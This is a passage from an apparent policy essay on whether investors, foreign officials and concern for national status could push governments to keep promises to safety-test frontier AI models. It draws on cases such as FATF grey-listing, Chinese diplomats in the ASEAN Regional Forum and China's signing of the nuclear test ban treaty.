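The strongest case for investors as an audience comes from the fight against money laundering, the disguising of criminal proceeds as honest income. The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to write standards for preventing it, and after the attacks of September 2001 the FATF began setting standards on terrorist financing too. It has about 40 members and no legal power over anyone, but it publishes two lists. The "grey list" is for countries that have promised to fix serious weaknesses, and the "black list" is for those the FATF considers most dangerous. In October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026), the FATF took Bulgaria, Ivory Coast, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco off the grey list and kept Iran, North Korea and Myanmar on the black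 list. The US Treasury's financial crime office told American banks to consider the changes when reviewing their risk policies.

*The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022), by the political scientist Julia Morse, explains how banks make it costly for a country to be on the FATF's grey list. The law requires banks to know who their customers are and to examine risky ones more closely, and regulators fine banks that don't. Morse puts these fines at close to $2 billion in 2021. But the law doesn't say which customers are risky, so banks rely heavily on the country a customer comes from. The grey list is convenient for this because the FATF grades countries against published standards, and a set number of failing grades makes a country eligible for listing.

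Foreign banks then take longer to check payments to and from the listed country and charge more for them. Some close their accounts with its banks. The country's banks, exporters and families with relatives abroad lose money. The banks, which seldom ask for stricter regulation, ask their government to meet the FATF's standards. In the Philippines, lending by foreign banks changed little when the FATF first put the country on its grey list, but fell sharply once the FATF threatened to move it to a worse category. Companies that handled migrants' payments home were among those that pressed for new laws.

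Almost all the countries the FATF listed had a strong law against financing terrorism within five years, compared with about a quarter of the others. Germany and Brazil, which were never listed, were slower than some listed countries. Morse found that the governments most dependent on cross-border banking acted fastest, which suggests they were responding to pressure from banks and not just to embarrassment.

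The banks in this account act because they fear their own regulators, even if they don't care about the country's reputation or believe that the country is dangerous.

### How much a listing costs

Researchers disagree about how much money listed countries lose. Morse estimated that foreign banks' lending to them fell by roughly 15 per cent. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, doubted that markets punish listed countries at all. In a later version of their work, they pointed out that Morse's estimate covered only 10 of 47 listed countries because of missing data. When they included the rest, the estimated fall shrank to 2 or 3 per cent and they could no longer distinguish it from zero. They also found no reliable fall in other kinds of investment or in World Bank aid.

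They also asked people who help banks screen customers how screening works. A bank may consult dozens of lists, which often disagree, and can buy detailed information about an individual customer, so a grade for a whole country adds little.

Newer work supports Morse. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, estimated that a listing cut inflows of money by between 1.3 and 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. A country with an annual output of $100 billion would lose between $325 million and $650 million a quarter. Inflows recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss after the FATF took a country off the list. The paper also found a sudden drop in inflows of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points on the dates when the FATF published its decisions. This suggests that the listing itself caused the drop, because a country's laws don't suddenly get worse that day. Kida and Paetzold (2021),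 in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a study for the International Monetary Fund, also found a large fall. However, Lagarda and Verastegui found the losses mainly in developing and emerging economies and in countries that are very open to trade and foreign money. The losses would probably be much smaller for the United States or China.

An FATF listing can influence a government even if the loss is small, as long as ministers expect it to be large. One official said the prospect of being listed concentrated policymakers' minds like "a gun to the head". Case-Ruchala and Nance think this belief explains much of the list's power. It would be hard to create such a belief from nothing for AI, though, because the FATF's list is backed by bank fines and the main financial centres.

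Banks can also harm people the critics weren't targeting. Some have stopped serving poor countries that bring in too little business to justify the risk, and Morse reports that for a time no foreign bank would work with Vanuatu or Nauru.

### The World Bank's ranking of business rules

The World Bank's Ease of Doing Business index ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. A low ranking carried no fine, but political scientists tested whether the index could influence investors. They asked 150 American investment professionals whether they would recommend investing in an unnamed emerging economy, and gave everyone the same figures for growth, inflation, unemployment and income. Some also read that the country ranked 30th in the index, and some that it ranked 130th.

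Investors who read that the country ranked 130th were about a point less willing, on a seven-point scale, to recommend the investment than those who saw no ranking. A rank of 30th made no clear difference. The country was imaginary, so the investors had no reputation to protect there and must have treated the low rank as information about risk. Real investors have much more information, so a single number would probably influence them less.

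Governments acted as if their place in the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business ranking mattered. India ranked about 130th when Narendra Modi's government set out to reach 50th and later 30th. The government cut the time needed to register a business from 27 days to one, and even ranked Indian states against each other. India was far too large for a lender to coerce, but its government still reorganised ministries to appeal to investors who might read the ranking.

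The index also shows how an organization that rates governments can lose investors' trust. In *Manipulation of the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business Index* (2021), Lisa Shmulyan describes noticing that Russia had risen sharply in the index while other signs suggested its business conditions were getting worse. President Putin had ordered his government to improve Russia's ranking. The World Bank cancelled the index in September 2021 after investigators found that it had been manipulated.

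### What an AI list would lack

Morse's earlier article, *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), argues that investors will enforce a standard when they trust the organisation that assesses countries and when those countries compete for capital. The FATF's experience suggests that the organisation's verdict should also be simple enough for banks to include in their risk calculations, and that banks should stand to lose their own money if they ignore it.

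Countries compete for AI investment, but no widely used list names those that fail to oversee frontier models. The consultancy Oxford Insights ranks governments on how ready they are to use AI, which is different from oversight, and a government may even rank higher for moving quickly. If every government published its test reports, it would be easy to list the countries that had broken a promise to test models. Identifying countries whose tests were too weak would require a judge with access to the models and enough standing to criticise the United States and China. The FATF never faced quite that problem, because its founders controlled the main financial centres and mostly had to get weaker countries to comply.

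It is even harder to link criticism directly to an investor's own losses. Regulators may fine a bank that ignores the grey list, but none fines a pension fund for owning shares in a developer that skipped a safety test. Without such a penalty, investors have to judge for themselves how lax oversight affects them, and many could reasonably conclude that they benefit from it.

### Lax oversight can be profitable

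Suppose, with invented figures, that skipping the test lets a developer launch early and earn an extra $300 million, but adds one percentage point to the chance of an accident that would do $50 billion of damage. The expected damage is $500 million, so skipping the test is bad for society. But the developer might pay only $10 billion of that damage before it went bankrupt or reached the limit of its legal liability. Its expected loss is then $100 million, which leaves its shareholders with an expected gain of $200 million. Everyone else bears an expected loss of $400 million.

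A pension fund that owns 1 per cent of the developer and 1 per cent of every other company would gain $2 million through its shares in the developer and, if all the other victims were companies, lose $4 million through its other shares. Large funds own shares in much of the economy, so they have some reason to object to a skipped test. But they would first have to estimate the chance of an accident, which nobody can do with much confidence, while the profit from an early launch will appear in the next quarter's accounts.

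In the simple model of the skipped test, investors account for 1.6 of the 10.8 units of expected cost. Without them, the total is 9.2, which is less than the 10 units the government gains by skipping the test, so the government skips it. If shareholders reward the early launch, their contribution becomes negative and the total falls below 9.2.

The fall in AI shares in the autumn of 2026 suggests that investors see slower data-centre construction as a risk. The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026) that the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5 per cent on 5 November, two days after the American midterm elections, to about 12 per cent below its October record. Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors were worried about how companies would finance their spending on AI,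 whether it would pay off, and whether the Democrats' victory would slow the construction of data centres.

Two of these worries were about money. The third was about government, but investors feared that politicians would become stricter, not that they had been too lax. These explanations are partly guesswork, since nobody can ask every seller why they sold. A ban on new data centres would also cost AI companies far more than a month's delay for a safety test, so the same investors might not mind the test much. Still, announcing tougher oversight would have been unlikely to calm the markets that week.

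### Insurers, banks and bondholders

People who bear the cost of accidents without sharing in AI profits have the best reason to want careful oversight. Cyber insurers, for example, can usually cover the losses from an attack on one client, but a model that helped criminals attack thousands of companies at once could produce more claims than they had planned for.

An insurer can protect itself without pressuring the government responsible. If an American developer releases an untested model, criminals can use it to attack a British hospital. The insurer might raise the hospital's premium or refuse to cover such attacks, but it cannot make the US government pay. With money laundering, much of the risk comes from customers in the listed country, so banks can pass the cost on to them.

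Insurers have begun to limit their cover for cyberattacks and AI. Since 2023 Lloyd's of London has required its cyber insurers to exclude the most destructive attacks by states. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims over generative AI. These exclusions leave customers with more of the risk, and companies that can't get cover may eventually complain to ministers. But the clauses apply whether or not the government has tested the model, so more careful testing wouldn't make a country's companies cheaper to insure.

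Banks are also attractive targets for cyberattacks, and they have more influence over governments than most victims. A bank that thought an untested model could help thieves steal from its accounts would have a strong reason to complain, although it might also be lending money to the developer.

Holders of government debt have less to fear. In September 2025 a cyber attack with no known link to a frontier model stopped production at Jaguar Land Rover for weeks, and the British government guaranteed a loan to the carmaker of up to £1.5 billion, about 0.05 per cent of the government's debt. Bondholders would notice an attack that shut down a payment system or a power grid for weeks, but they can't easily tell in advance which government will have to pay for it. An AI boom also brings in tax revenue, which makes a government's bonds safer.

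Investors react to AI policy when it affects sales. In April 2025 the United States told the chipmaker Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia announced a charge of about $5.5 billion, and its shares fell by about 7 per cent the next day. But no lender or insurer appears to have charged a government more, and no agency appears to have lowered a government's credit rating, because it oversaw frontier AI badly or broke a promise about it.

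Bank supervisors are probably best placed to change that. They already penalise banks for careless dealings with risky customers, and could also penalise them for running important systems on models nobody has independently tested. Banks would then want to know which countries' tests they could rely on, and if a government had let its leading developer skip a test, the developer's customers might complain to that government.

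## Fellow officials and the pressure to fit in

Bank supervisors meet their foreign counterparts several times a year and agree on common rules without a treaty. Diplomats, competition authorities and, since 2024, the people who test AI systems for governments have similar meetings. An official may find it painful to tell these colleagues that a promised safety test never took place, even if nobody at home has noticed the breach. The official suffers first, and the government loses something only if the official then argues with ministers, delays a decision or resigns.

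Fellow officials are also better than most audiences at spotting a poor test. Someone who runs similar tests for another government would probably notice if a test left out the most dangerous capabilities.

### Conforming without being convinced

Goodman and Jinks (2004), in *How to Influence States*, distinguish three ways states influence one another: coercion, persuasion and acculturation. They criticise legal scholars for concentrating on the first two, although both face serious obstacles in human rights law. Acculturation means adopting a group's behaviour because of pressure to fit in, and it requires neither a good argument nor a reward.

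Suppose the head of a national testing institute has always kept its results secret and now begins to publish them. Other governments may have threatened to stop sharing information with her, which would be coercion. Or a foreign colleague may have shown her a case in which outside researchers found a serious mistake in a published report, so that she now thinks publication improves the tests. That would be persuasion. Under acculturation, she still doubts that publication is much use, but she publishes because every other institute at their meetings does and she is tired of explaining why hers doesn't.

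An outsider would see the same published reports in all three cases until circumstances change. A coerced official goes back to secrecy once the threat lapses, and a persuaded one does so if she learns that criminals are using the reports. An official who was only fitting in goes back when her fellow officials do.

Goodman and Jinks developed the theory further in *Socializing States* (2013). Stubbins Bates reports in *Sophisticated Constructivism in Human Rights Compliance Theory* (2014) that they accept that acculturation may produce only superficial conformity, and that states copy bad practices as well as good ones. Acculturation can even cause a "race to the middle", in which states converge on mediocre compliance. If most AI institutes ran three-day tests, a government that ran thirty-day tests would have an easy excuse to cut them short.

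Copying can also spread an institution to places that have little use for it. The political scientist Martha Finnemore showed in 1993 that dozens of countries had created government bodies for science policy after UNESCO promoted the idea, including some with hardly any scientists. AI institutes have spread quickly too. Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023, and Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea had followed by the end of 2024. Some of these institutes do serious work, but a government may have founded one mainly because its peers had them.

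Stubbins Bates points to another inference in the book, that precise treaty terms may help states agree on a text without making them comply more. That is surprising, because voters and journalists can check a precise pledge more easily. But an official trying to fit in looks at what colleagues do and may pay little attention to the wording.

### Chinese diplomats in an Asian security forum

The most detailed evidence on how foreign colleagues change officials concerns Chinese diplomats. *Social States* (Johnston 2007) follows them through four international security forums between 1980 and 2000 and distinguishes three processes. In mimicking, newcomers copy others because they don't yet know how to behave. In social influence, they respond to approval and disapproval from a group whose opinion they value. In persuasion, they change their beliefs. The first two processes overlap heavily with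 acculturation.

An earlier chapter, Johnston's *Socialization in International Institutions* (2003), looks for persuasion in the ASEAN Regional Forum, where Southeast Asian states discuss security with China, the United States, Japan and others. Johnston expected persuasion to work best in small groups that deliberate and decide by consensus, and on newcomers who have few fixed views and some freedom from their governments. The forum had 22 members and no power to punish anyone. China was a newcomer, and one senior Chinese analyst told Johnston that before joining, China hadn't known its own interests on many of the forum's subjects because nobody had needed to research them.

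Before China joined the ASEAN Regional Forum in 1994, its officials and analysts dismissed such forums as largely irrelevant and expected the United States or Japan to dominate them. That year China opposed proposals from Canada and Australia for working meetings between the annual sessions of foreign ministers. It accepted them in 1995, after grumbling about the term "working groups". In 1996 it offered to co-chair one with the Philippines, which it hosted the following March. China's rhetoric also changed. The foreign minister's first speech to the forum had listed traditional principles such as the peaceful settlement of disputes, but by late 1997 a Chinese paper described security as "win-win rather than zero-sum".

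Only a few people worked on this policy, in a foreign ministry division of perhaps eight or ten overworked officers. Some of them began protecting the forum from their own government. A Canadian official told Johnston that they apparently didn't tell Beijing when other delegations suggested Europe's security conference as a model, because that conference also dealt with human rights. They sometimes helped foreigners word proposals so that Beijing would accept them. But at the March 1997 meeting, which many army observers attended, the same diplomats stuck to a proposal they had earlier hinted they would drop.

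Johnston considers several less flattering explanations. Nobody had bribed or threatened China. The forum had no means of doing so, and the United States, the most likely source of pressure, was unsure whether the forum was worth much. If the diplomats had been pretending, they should have resisted more as the forum moved on to sensitive subjects such as the South China Sea, but they became more comfortable. If their real aim had been to undermine American alliances, China's hardliners, who were mostly in the army, should have been the forum's strongest supporters, but they liked the new language least.

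He finds it harder to dismiss the possibility that Chinese officials had simply learned that the forum was harmless. He answers that it was becoming less harmless, at least to a suspicious government, because its agenda increasingly touched on military power. The diplomats who attended found this reassuring but worried that their colleagues who stayed in Beijing would not.

This is a good answer, but the diplomats may also have had a career interest in the forum. In January 1998 the ministry gave the forum its own division, and Johnston notes that the officials soon had to defend their territory against the arms control department. People whose jobs depend on a forum will usually want it to succeed, whether or not anyone has persuaded them of its principles. The difference may not matter much to foreign critics, since either motive gives them an ally inside the government.

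It is less clear that these allies changed what China did. Johnston says he leaves part of China's secretive policy process unexamined. Some of the diplomats he studied believed that the forum had made China less likely to use force in the South China Sea. They may well have been sincere, but they did not command the navy. From late 2013 China built artificial islands on disputed reefs there and put military bases on several of them, and in 2016 it rejected an international tribunal's ruling against its claims.

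### Regulators and their foreign counterparts

Some officials do have power of their own. Anne-Marie Slaughter's *A New World Order* (2004) starts from the observation that regulators and judges deal directly with their foreign counterparts, often without going through diplomats. Political scientists call a group of officials in regular direct contact a transgovernmental network. Slaughter describes networks that exchange information, help members enforce their laws or bring national rules closer together. Members meet repeatedly and depend on one another's help, so each has a professional reputation to protect.

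Kal Raustiala examined how networks of regulators spread rules in securities, competition and environmental regulation in *The Architecture of International Cooperation* (2002). The American securities regulator, for instance, signed memoranda with foreign counterparts in which each side promised to help with the other's investigations. A foreign regulator could keep this promise only if the law let it collect the evidence, so it had a reason to ask its government for new powers. Foreign regulators also received American training and advice, and tended to adopt American methods. Raustiala concluded that networks often carry rules from powerful regulators to weaker ones.

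In *Transgovernmental Networks and Domestic Policy Convergence* (2010), Bach and Newman tested the effect of networks on rules against insider trading, the use of confidential information to buy or sell shares. Their data covered 116 countries from 1977 to 2006. They found that cooperation between regulators was related to convergence in national policy, which supports Slaughter and Raustiala.

This doesn't show that embarrassment made regulators copy their colleagues, because a country that wants foreign investors has a financial reason both to join the network and to ban insider trading. Maggetti and Gilardi (2011) cite Bach and Newman for the point that power also matters inside these networks. If the United States supplies most of the expertise and controls the largest market, a smaller country's regulator may be following the United States rather than fitting in with a group. That would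 be bad for critics of American AI policy, because the strongest member of such a network feels the least pressure to conform.

Adopting a rule is also easier than applying it. In *The World Price of Insider Trading* (2002), Utpal Bhattacharya and Hazem Daouk found that 87 of the 103 countries with stock markets at the end of 1998 had laws against insider trading, but only 38 had ever prosecuted anybody under them.

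### What negotiators and reviewers say

Researchers have also asked officials directly whether pressure works on them. Dannenberg, Lumkowsky, Carlton and Victor (2023) surveyed 910 people who had registered for UN climate conferences, many of them diplomats who had helped design the Paris Agreement. According to UC San Diego's *Naming and Shaming Can be Effective to Get Countries to Act*, 77 per cent supported comparing countries' efforts using the progress reports the agreement requires, and 57 per cent expected naming and shaming to substantially affect climate policy in their own country.

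At least a fifth of respondents therefore supported the comparison without expecting it to have much effect in their own country. Respondents who expected the most effect tended to come from democracies with good political institutions, where the public worried about climate change and the government had made ambitious, credible promises. The researchers concluded that shaming probably works least well on countries without strong democratic institutions, including China. They still consider it useful, because even a committed government may fall short when conditions change. They suggest that international visibility helped keep European governments to their climate goals when Russian gas ran short and coal looked attractive.

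These respondents know how climate policy is made, but they have also spent years building a system that relies on transparency and may want to believe that it works. They were also asked about naming and shaming in general, so those who expected it to work may have been thinking of angry voters at home rather than embarrassment in front of foreign officials. The link with democracy suggests that many were.

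Respondents overwhelmingly wanted scientists and neutral bodies such as the UN to name the countries at fault. Emily Carlton, one of the researchers, points out that such organisations exist to get countries to cooperate and don't usually condemn them, and that campaigners and the media are more effective at condemning them. This may be part of why officials prefer the UN and scientists as judges.

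Carraro, Conzelmann and Jongen (2019) distinguish more directly between pressure from colleagues and pressure from the public in *Fears of peers?*, using a survey and interviews with people who took part in five peer reviews. In a peer review, officials from several governments examine another government's record and recommend changes. A delegate feels peer pressure from the others in the room, and public pressure if outsiders read the results, so a confidential review can produce peer pressure without public pressure.

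Both kinds of pressure existed, but their strength varied from review to review. The policy area, the host organisation and the participants' expertise didn't explain the variation. The designers of an AI review therefore couldn't assume that it would put pressure on governments merely because respected engineers carried it out or a well-regarded organisation hosted it.

### How much can an embarrassed official do?

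Even if officials feel the pressure, they may respond only on paper. A delegate can bring home a new policy document, have a minister sign it and report success at the next meeting. Insider trading laws suggest this is common. But a document can still help people who want to act on it, as activists found with the treaties their governments had signed for show. Johnston similarly argues that once official papers in China had endorsed "mutual security", supporters of cooperation could defend positions in internal debates that would previously have sounded disloyal.

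Officials may also be too junior to influence policy. Bank supervisors can order a bank to raise more capital, while a diplomat can only make recommendations to their government. Slaughter argues that colleagues abroad can strengthen an official's position at home, for instance by letting her tell ministers that every comparable regulator would reject what they propose. This works better on a minister who needs something from those regulators than on one who thinks they are interfering.

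A more basic difficulty is that officials change jobs. A diplomat may spend three years absorbing a forum's habits and then move to a consulate elsewhere. The diplomats Johnston studied left behind a specialist division, which can train newcomers in the same habits and defend its own work. But a new government that dislikes its predecessor's projects can abolish an office more easily than a law.

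Ministers could make the opposite objection, that networks influence officials too much. The Chinese diplomats who kept foreign suggestions out of their reports were withholding information from the government they served. Maggetti and Gilardi mention criticisms of networks as closed, slow to change and prone to co-optation. A minister who suspects an official of working for foreign friends will stop listening to that official, who then loses the influence that made her worth persuading.

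Critics can weaken the pressure to fit in by applying every other kind of pressure at once. Goodman and Jinks (2013), in *Social Mechanisms to Promote International Human Rights*, warn against assuming that different kinds of pressure reinforce one another. An official fits in with foreign colleagues because she sees them as people like herself. If their governments threaten sanctions at the same time, her minister will see those colleagues as opponents, and she may start to as well.

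### Where AI officials meet

The closest thing to a network of AI regulators is a group of government testing bodies. Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 its members, which did not include China, renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain's AI Security Institute as coordinator.

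The members have run joint tests to learn how much results depend on method. In one exercise in 2025 they tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, for leaks of sensitive information, help with fraud and weaknesses in cybersecurity. Several institutes ran similar tests in different languages and compared their findings. Joint testing could teach officials to recognise a careless test, and it gives them a reason to run their own tests carefully, because their counterparts might notice if they didn't.

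Under the G7's Hiroshima reporting framework, which the OECD has run since February 2025, companies that develop advanced AI voluntarily answer questions about how they identify and manage risks, and the OECD publishes their answers. Government officials discuss and revise the questions, as they did in May 2026, but they don't have to report on their own conduct, so a government that had excused a developer from a test would not have to disclose it.

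Governments do meet face to face at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but in a large group. Tanner and colleagues report that the first session lasted two days in July 2026 and that the United States took part at working level, sending a senior adviser from the White House science office. The second session is due in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly has not so far provided for a third. The table compares these settings with the Asian forum that Johnston studied.

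| Setting | Participants | Contact | What officials discuss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASEAN Regional Forum, 1990s | 22 | Yearly ministerial session, with meetings in between | Governments' own security policies |
| Network of AI institutes | Ten at launch | Meetings and joint tests | Testing methods |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | G7, with the OECD | Regular work among officials | How companies manage risk |
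| UN Global Dialogue | 193 states, plus companies and others | Two sessions planned | AI policy in general |

The institutes' network is the best place for persuasion and acculturation, since it is small and its members work on shared technical problems. But no member reviews whether another's government has kept its promises. As a modest first step, the network could ask each institute to list the major models released in its country that year and say which of them it had tested, for how long and for what. Any gaps would be awkward for the institute, even if no one mentioned them.

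Members would also have to decide whether to invite China. Johnston describes an argument by George Downs and others that an organisation should begin with committed states and admit doubtful ones gradually, so that the newcomers can't weaken the rules. If officials pick up habits from their colleagues, it makes more sense to admit doubtful states early, as the Asian forum did. Early admission is harder for AI testing than for most subjects, because a method for testing whether a model can help build a weapon may also help someone build one. The members could share their reporting habits with Chinese officials and keep the most dangerous test questions to themselves.

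### Do AI officials share professional standards?

Testing officials can be ashamed of breaking a professional rule only if their profession has one. Central bankers have had decades to work out what a sound bank looks like, but the oldest AI institutes date from 2023, and their members still disagree about what a good test result would prove. They probably do agree on some basic rules of scientific conduct, such as describing their methods and not hiding inconvenient results. According to Tanner and colleagues, AI policy specialists at a discussion in July 2026 generally agreed that independent evaluation was needed beyond the government institutes.

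Officials outside the institutes have less in common. In the written consultations before the UN dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (the skills and infrastructure to use and govern AI) first. Most other groups ranked safety first. A delegate from a country without enough computers may not think less of an American colleague over a skipped test.

There are also signs that standards follow the strongest members. Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name in February 2025. The United States dropped "Safety" from its own institute's name that June, and the network did the same in December. The new names may describe the same work, and the network may just have wanted to keep Washington involved. But a race to the middle might also begin this way, with officials adjusting to a powerful member instead of pressing it to change.

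### Testing officials and the people who decide

The American order of June 2026 shows that testing officials can be far removed from the decision. Tanner and colleagues report that it gives the lead on early access to frontier models to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the American member of the testing network, is only to be consulted. It isn't clear whether the new arrangements will connect to that member's tests. The officials whom foreign testers know best may therefore learn that a test was skipped after someone else has approved skipping it.

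Security agencies have foreign colleagues too. In November 2023 British and American cybersecurity agencies published guidelines for building AI systems securely, with the support of agencies from 18 countries in all. The intelligence services of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have shared secrets since the Cold War. An American official might mind a complaint from that group far more than one from a UN delegate, because the group is small and its members rely on each other's information. But its professional standards mainly concern protecting secrets and staying ahead of adversaries. Its members might be appalled if a developer failed to guard a model against theft, but have little objection to a rushed test that got them the model sooner.

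A head of government can overrule all of these officials. The diplomats Johnston studied had room to change their views because, at first, the forum mattered little to China's leaders. Presidents now deal with frontier AI themselves, so officials have less freedom than they would on a dull technical question. As a mild example, the G7 leaders said nothing about the Hiroshima framework weeks after officials had updated it.

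An official could still change the outcome of a close decision. In the simple model of the skipped test, the government gains 10 units by skipping it and expects to lose 8.8 if voters hear nothing. Suppose that foreign colleagues have a 0.9 chance of learning that the test was skipped, that the institute's head then has a 0.2 chance of resigning in protest, and that the government would lose 10 units if she did. This raises the expected loss by 1.8 units to 10.6, so the government runs the test. If she has only a 0.1 chance of resigning, the expected loss is 9.7 and the government skips the test. These figures are invented too, but they illustrate why her rank matters. Her resignation would cause a loss of 10 units only if ministers need her, or if it makes the news and voters then hear about the skipped test.

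A government that wanted its promise to last could make the official harder to ignore. It could require her signature, which she could refuse to give, before an untested model is released, or it could require a minister who overrules her to publish the reasons. Her foreign colleagues would then know whom to ask.

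## Standing among states and the wish to be seen as responsible

Heads of government can mind foreign disapproval as much as any testing official, and they don't have to persuade a minister before acting on it. They mind it partly because they worry about their country's status. In 1952 a British cabinet paper argued for keeping the Falkland Islands because the loss of prestige from giving them up would be "wholly out of proportion" to the money saved. At the Potsdam conference in 1945, Truman, Churchill and Stalin couldn't agree on who should enter the room first, so they came in at the same time through three doors.

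### Why a government might pay to keep its rank

The political scientist Jonathan Renshon defines status as standing in a "status community", the group of states that a government sees itself as competing with. Status can also mean membership of a group, such as the great powers. In both senses it is relative, so a country can lose status simply because its competitors rise. Status also depends on shared beliefs. A state ranks high when most states think that the others rank it high, so the admiration of one neighbour is not enough.

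Other governments consult a high-ranking state before making decisions, and they interfere with it less. Leaders also enjoy high rank for its own sake, as people do in any group. A government may therefore give up something valuable to protect its standing, even if nobody has threatened its trade, loans or alliances.

In the simple model of the skipped AI test, other states harm the government only if they act. But a country loses status as soon as other states think less of it, even if they do nothing. When voters heard nothing, the expected loss was 1.2 units too small to deter the government from skipping the test, so ministers who valued the lost standing at more than 1.2 units would run it.

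Nobody knows how to measure that last figure. Renshon argued in 2017 that scholars were far more confident about the importance of status than their evidence justified. His own research found that states with less recognition than their power seemed to deserve were more likely to start conflicts, so a government that cares about its rank won't necessarily behave well to improve it.

### Three ways to rise

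Larson and Shevchenko (2010), in *Status Seekers*, use a theory from social psychology to explain Chinese and Russian foreign policy since the Cold War. According to this theory, groups want an identity that is both distinctive and positive. A group that ranks lower than it would like can try to join the leaders by copying them, as Poland and Hungary did when they adopted Western institutions to enter NATO and the EU. It can compete with the leaders in the areas where they are strong, as the Soviet Union did in the arms race. Or it can try to excel at something else, as India did in the 1950s. Its army and economy were weak, but Nehru made it a leading voice of the states that refused to take sides in the Cold War.

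Only a state that wants to join the leading states has much reason to mind their criticism, since they decide whether to admit it. A state competing with them expects them to complain, and may take their complaints as a sign that it is catching up. A state that excels at something else can reply that the leaders are judging it by the wrong standard, though it may still mind criticism from the countries whose admiration it seeks. Nehru's India would have minded a rebuke from Egypt or Indonesia over colonialism more than one from Washington over its trade policy.

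It is often hard to tell which strategy a government is following. *Socialisation* argues that China and Russia absorbed Western norms thoroughly and that this enabled them to challenge the Western-led hierarchy. A Chinese AI testing institute modelled on Britain's might therefore be an attempt to win acceptance or to show that China can do the same job better.

The theory also implies that leaders can use status as a reward. The Belfer Center's *Prestige Matters*, a policy brief based on Larson and Shevchenko's article, says that China and Russia are more likely to contribute to global governance when they expect it to enhance their prestige. It adds that real cooperation requires letting both countries keep their distinctive identities, without demanding Western democratic reforms. On this view, critics who want China to test its AI models would do better to ask for the tests without also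 demanding political reform.

### China and the nuclear test ban

The best evidence that a great power will give something up to protect its image comes from the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions. Negotiations ran in Geneva from January 1994 to August 1996. According to Johnson (2013), in *Embedding the CTBT in norms law and practice*, China tested nuclear weapons once or twice a year during the talks. China signed on the day the treaty opened for signature, 24 September 1996.

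China gave up a good deal by agreeing to stop nuclear testing. It had carried out about 45 tests, against more than a thousand by the United States, so it had far less data for designing new warheads by computer. Its military scientists had deep reservations about the ban. Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, say the test ban was the first multilateral treaty in which China agreed to cap its own weapons capabilities in a verifiable way. Its earlier nuclear agreements, such as those on Antarctica and outer space, hadn't really limited its arsenal.

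In return, China got approval and avoided standing alone. Johnston, who studied these talks as well as Chinese diplomats in an Asian security forum, thinks China cooperated against its material interest in power when it signed. He looked for bribes and threats that might explain the decision and thought them unimportant. His Chinese interviewees talked instead about the country's image and about not resisting a worldwide trend.

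The timing fits his reading. The United States, Russia and Britain had all stopped testing by the end of 1992. France broke its own moratorium in September 1995 and held its last test in January 1996, which left China as the only country still testing. China had also presented itself for decades as a champion of disarmament and of the developing world, and most developing countries wanted the ban. When China announced in July 1996 that it would stop testing, it described the decision partly as a response to the appeals of states without nuclear weapons. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs records that the UN General Assembly approved the treaty that September by 158 votes to 3, with India, Bhutan and Libya voting against.

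When status is at stake, a country that rejects a restriction becomes more isolated and conspicuous as others accept it, which gives it more reason to join them. Ordinarily, wider acceptance makes it more tempting for the last country to take advantage of the rest. Suppose, with invented figures, that further nuclear tests are worth 7 units to China, and that each of the other four nuclear powers that has stopped testing adds 2 units to China's embarrassment if it continues. While France is the only other country still testing, the embarrassment is 6 units and China continues. Once France stops, it rises to 8 units and China does better to stop too, although its tests are worth as much as before.

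### Other reasons to sign

China may also have signed because the treaty would do little harm to its security. CISAC's *China and the CTBT Negotiations* says that China already had an effective nuclear force for self-defence, had promised never to use it first, and wanted a peaceful environment in which to develop its economy. A country with those aims doesn't need a large variety of warheads, and the treaty would also stop richer powers from testing new ones. The paper is friendly to Beijing (it praises the Chinese delegation's "serious and responsible attitude") and might be expected to present the decision as principled and prudent, yet it also says that China wanted to keep up with the trend of the modern world.

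China also protected itself by insisting that the treaty not take full legal force until every state able to test had joined, including India, Pakistan and Israel. India and Pakistan have never signed, and the treaty is still not in force. China has signed but not ratified it. In February 2026 the United States accused China of holding a secret nuclear test in 2020, which China denied.

There was some material pressure too. Gill and Medeiros describe how Japan suspended its grants to China after a Chinese test in May 1995, then froze them for the rest of that year. Some analysts thought China called off a test that autumn to avoid losing more. But most of Japan's official money for China came as low-interest loans, and Japan left those alone even after the test of July 1996. Once China had signed, the two governments began negotiating a new package of about $5.3 billion. Jiang Zemin could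 have foreseen that, but a few more months of Japanese patience would have been too little to justify a permanent limit on China's weapons.

An offer of technology would have been worth more to China. The Japan Times' *Chinese nuclear threat is real* (1999), an opinion article, cites a *New York Times* report that the American defence secretary had offered China computer-simulation technology in 1994 in exchange for its signature. The writer assumed that China expected a breakthrough of this kind to replace testing. If the offer was real and China accepted it, Johnston's case would be much weaker, but the article gives no evidence that China ever received the technology.

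*Coercive Engagement* agrees with Johnston that the United States neither threatened nor paid China, but denies that China had absorbed any new values. It argues that Washington and its allies trapped Chinese leaders by quoting their public commitments back to them. The slogan it mentions, "peaceful rise", became prominent only in 2003, but China had already promised on 5 October 1993, the day of one of its tests, to help conclude a treaty by 1996. The two explanations overlap, because being caught in a contradiction embarrasses a government only if it cares what onlookers think.

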